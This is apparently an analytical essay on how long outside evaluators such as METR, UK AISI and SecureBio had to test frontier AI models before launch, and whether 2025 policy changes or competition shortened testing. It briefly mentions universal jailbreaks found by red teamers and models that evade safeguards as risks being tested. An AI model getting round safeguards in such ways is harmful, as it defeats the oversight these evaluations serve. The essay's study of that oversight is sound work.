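| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR | Length of access | About 14 | METR |

The table leaves out METR's week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it probably came after the launch. It also leaves out the "less than a week" that some o3 testers had, because nobody has identified those testers.

### Four possible histories

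Four different histories could lie behind these numbers, and each predicts a different pattern:

- A break in 2025. Testing times for the same tester would be fairly level until January 2025, then drop and stay low.
- A steady decline since GPT-4. Each launch would get less time than the one before, by a similar proportion, and nothing special would happen in 2025.
- An early drop followed by a plateau. Most of the fall would come between GPT-4 and the middle of 2024, and later times would go up and down without a trend.
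- No common trend. The direction would depend on the developer and the tester, so that one evaluator's time could grow while another's shrank.

The last of these would fit almost any set of numbers, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it than for the other three.

### From six months to one week

Testing time at OpenAI can't have declined steadily at anything like the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. By OpenAI's figures, it fell from about 180 days to 7 in 14 months, which amounts to halving every three months. At that rate, testers would have had about half a day with o3 in April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o. METR had at least 15 days, and even the Financial Times' sources spoke of days rather than hours.

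The two starting figures aren't comparable anyway, since GPT-4's 180 days include retraining and GPT-4o's seven cover a single round of tests.

Outside red teaming gives a better comparison. OpenAI's outside red teamers had about 180 days with versions of GPT-4, 70 with GPT-4o before its launch, 35 to 42 with o1-preview and 36 with GPT-5.6. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the testing time halved about every ten months. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, red teamers would have had around 12 days with GPT-5.6. They had three times as long, about the same as with o1-preview 22 months earlier.

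The figures look most like an early drop, largely over by September 2024, followed by a plateau. But the sequence has only four launches, and the testers' work differed between them. GPT-4o's red teamers spent much of their time on speech, while those for GPT-5.6 concentrated on universal jailbreaks. GPT-5 is also hard to place in the sequence, because UK AISI worked on its safeguards for more than two months while a group of biologists had ten days.

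The documented testing times for final versions show no decline. They are at most four days for GPT-4, about a week for GPT-4o, and at most a week for METR's main results on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because these figures come from different teams, they can't establish a rise, but they don't support the idea that developers once tested finished models for months.

### METR's evaluations

METR provides the most useful series because one organisation did broadly similar work each time. It actively tested o1-preview for 6 days in 2024. In 2025 it tested GPT-4.5 for at most 7 days, o3 for 15 to 21, GPT-5 for about 21 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for 14. The 2024 figure is the shortest in the series, whereas a drop in testing time in 2025 should have made it the longest.

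There are too few evaluations to conclude that testing time rose instead. Including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR has five evaluations of known length from 2025 and one from 2024. If the year made no difference, the 2024 evaluation would have a one-in-six chance of being the shortest and the same chance of being the longest. Even the most extreme order possible therefore couldn't establish a break, because researchers usually want a probability below one in 20 before they rule out luck.

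Changing the list of evaluations changes the chance only slightly. It is one in five without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and adding Claude Opus 5.5 from 2026 to the original six makes it one in seven. With only one figure from 2024, METR would need 19 figures from later years to bring the chance down to one in 20.

A second figure from 2024 would make far more difference. If METR had spent longer on two models in 2024 than on any of the five in 2025, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 21. METR did other evaluations that year. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's partnerships on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its upgrade and o1, but METR has not published how long it had with any of these models.

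The six days for o1-preview also make 2024 look worse than it was, because they leave out METR's work on an early version. The three weeks for GPT-5 cover every checkpoint, and counting o1-preview the same way gives up to 14 days. By this count, METR's testing time hardly changed in 2025, when its evaluations averaged 12 to 16 days, depending on whether one includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and which figures one uses for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

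Adding other evaluators and counting from first access to release gives nine access windows across METR, UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio. The only one from 2024, METR's 17 days with o1-preview, ranks third or fourth longest, behind GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and possibly o3. A window picked at random would rank third or higher 33% of the time, and fourth or higher 44% of the time. This larger sample also shows no sign of a break in 2025, though the comparison is rougher because a biology test and a test of autonomous work may need different amounts of time.

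### Government testers and Claude

UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models got shorter, but the decline appears only if Opus 4.6 is included. That model came out in February 2026, more than a year after the change of government in Washington.

The only known figure from before 2025 is for Claude 3, which UK AISI had no time to test before release. The shortest known access window for any Claude model therefore came before the political change. CAISI, the body most exposed to American politics, had a week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

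If the METR and UK AISI figures are right, METR's time with OpenAI's models was level or rising through August 2025, while UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models later fell. This would be expected if there were no common trend, but a few launches with unusual schedules could equally explain it.

### January and February 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. On 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Later that week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

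The order set no minimum testing time and gave outside evaluators no right of access. They had access through voluntary agreements, which remained in place after the change of government. Revoking the order therefore didn't directly free any company to test for fewer days. It may have had an indirect effect if managers who no longer expected questions from federal officials found it easier to refuse a safety team's request for another week.

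The revocation alone does not explain how METR's access to OpenAI's models changed in 2025, because the access grew longer while the policy stayed the same. METR had only a week with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February, 38 days after the revocation. That short access could reflect the new policy, but the company had probably planned much of the launch before the inauguration. METR had two to three times as long with o3, released in April, 86 days after the revocation. Its longest known access was to GPT-5, released after 199 days.

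A delayed effect would fit the figures better, since METR had less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than with GPT-5, and UK AISI's time with Claude fell after that. But METR was asking a narrower question about Codex-Max, and a delay of seven months or more leaves plenty of time for other causes.

There is some evidence from 2026 that a government can lengthen a testing window. After the White House began to favour testing again that June, OpenAI described the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The general release followed 13 days after the preview began. SecureBio tested the biological safeguards after the limited release and found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio did not say whether it finished before the general release.

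If a government can add 13 days, its loss of interest might also lead developers to cut some. The two cases differ, though, because officials made a request in 2026 but withdrew a reporting rule in 2025. Developers can also limit a release for other reasons. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-6 Astra to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Such phased releases make access windows harder to compare with those of 2024, since testers may have much less time before the first customers get a model than before everyone does.

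### Competition, smaller releases and automation

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on many tests. About a week later, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. A simple comparison of launches before and after 20 January therefore can't separate the effect of politics from that of DeepSeek.

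Competition also explains events that the policy change cannot. OpenAI allegedly chose GPT-4o's launch date because of Google's developer conference, and the Financial Times' sources blamed rivals for the pressure in 2025. But METR had its longest access in the summer of 2025, when the market was at least as crowded as in 2024, so competition doesn't determine the length of every testing window. OpenAI could hand over a checkpoint earlier to give METR more time without delaying GPT-5.

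OpenAI was also releasing models more often, and most of this acceleration happened before January 2025. It released GPT-4o 426 days after GPT-4, and o1-preview 122 days after that. The full o1 followed 84 days later, GPT-4.5 another 84 days after that, and o3 48 days after GPT-4.5. Counting GPT-4 Turbo and o3-mini would make some of these gaps shorter. A six-month testing programme like GPT-4's doesn't fit into a 48-day gap unless testers work on several models at once.

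Frequent releases may also need less testing if each model is only slightly better than the last. The AEF-1 standard, as quoted by miclchen, recommends at least 20 business days only for "substantially novel systems". After testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR made a six-month forecast with a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered anything below 20 hours too short for the dangers it was studying.

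METR's next listed evaluation of an OpenAI model came seven months later, for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in between. METR may have tested those two models without publishing a separate report. If it didn't test them, its testing time for them was zero, and an average of published times leaves those zeros out. More frequent releases could therefore reduce testing without lowering any published figure.

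Automation is a weaker explanation for short outside tests. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020. Ten thousand such chips could do that in three days, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much automated testing was done. The best attack the search found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI added protections.

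Human testers still found problems that automated testing had missed. UK AISI discovered universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected further red teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI's four private red teams had also worked for over a month. Automation may have shortened some of the company's internal tests, but for this launch OpenAI used it in addition to a long period of outside testing.

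SecureBio used both methods during its eight days with GPT-5.5. Most of the scores came from standard question sets and automated tasks, while three experienced biologists questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total, or roughly seven hours each. GPT-4's outside experts spent 10 to 40 hours each. The model's refusals limited what SecureBio could learn from one set of protein-design tasks, and more days would not have solved that problem.

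### The case for a 2025 effect

The case for a break in 2025 is more convincing if one looks beyond METR. METR had three weeks with earlier checkpoints of o3, but that doesn't refute the Financial Times' sources if they meant the final version. There is no published series of testing times for final versions that could confirm or rule out a fall in 2025.

Companies also became less strict about their own procedures that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI published its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day before it launched o3.

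Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI, whose old rules had barred the release of high-risk models, would now consider releasing one if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI stopped testing for persuasion before release and, according to Adler, no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

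None of these changes specifies how long testing should last, but removing a test can shorten the schedule. OpenAI's 2024 persuasion study included a one-week follow-up, so dropping such studies saves at least a week on that part of its work. Fine-tuning a model and testing the result also takes time. OpenAI made these changes less than three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, when it had little reason to fear criticism from Washington.

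The revision relaxed some requirements, but some experts praised its clearer risk categories and its attention to new threats, such as models that evade safeguards. Requiring adequate safeguards for high-risk models can also add work before a launch, because somebody has to test those safeguards. For example, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI rated high-risk in biology and cybersecurity, went through a month of outside red teaming.

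### The case against it

The best evidence against a break in 2025 is that testers already had a week or less with GPT-4o and Claude 3 in 2024, when President Biden's executive order required companies to report their tests. The rise in METR's testing time during 2025 is too uncertain to prove an improvement, but we would expect a fall if there had been a break.

OpenAI's new framework also points to competition rather than politics. The company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this a race to the bottom, and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. Neither blamed the new administration in the remarks Goldman and Kahn quoted.

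Europe was also retreating from testing for disinformation. Goldman and Kahn noted that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the draft EU code of practice, which had made such tests voluntary instead of mandatory. European officials may have been responding to American pressure, but they may also have agreed with the researcher who told Fortune that persuasion is hard to measure before release.

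A supporter of the 2025 explanation could answer that government policy and competition work together. A company under pressure from DeepSeek might have kept its older rules if it had expected the White House to object. This is plausible, and testing times alone can't rule it out. But it is a weaker claim than that the policy change caused testing time to collapse, because the pressure to launch quickly would have existed anyway.

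### What companies and testers left unpublished

The published figures may also be misleading because companies and testers choose which ones to release. OpenAI said when its private red teams began their month with GPT-5.6, but not how long METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio spent evaluating the same model. METR had published a dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and SecureBio had published its access dates for GPT-5.5, but neither did so in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. There may be an innocent reason for this, but if those evaluations were short, the published record includes the favourable figure and leaves out the unfavourable ones.

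Reporting habits can bias the record in the opposite direction by making short tests more visible than long ones. An evaluator often mentions the length of a test to explain its limits, as METR did when it wrote that it had worked on o3 for "only three weeks". An evaluator that had plenty of time has less reason to mention it. Employees are also more likely to contact a journalist about a rushed launch than about an unhurried one. The Financial Times report may have made testers and reporters pay more attention to short tests from April 2025.

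That report also gave OpenAI a reason to publish longer testing times, or to give METR more time so that it could publish a longer figure. The apparent rise during 2025 would come from changes in disclosure if OpenAI had only been choosing longer times to publish. If it gave METR more time, the rise would be real, but limited to testers whose work the public was likely to see. Some evaluations are missing from the record of testing times, such as the one of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which METR (2025) listed without dates.

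The result for METR could change if we knew how long it had to test the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their releases in late 2024. METR, Anthropic and OpenAI have the dates. If METR had four weeks with each model, its 2024 average, including 14 days for o1-preview, would be 23 days, and testing time would have fallen by between a third and a half in 2025. If it had three days with each, the average would be about seven days, and testing time would have roughly doubled.
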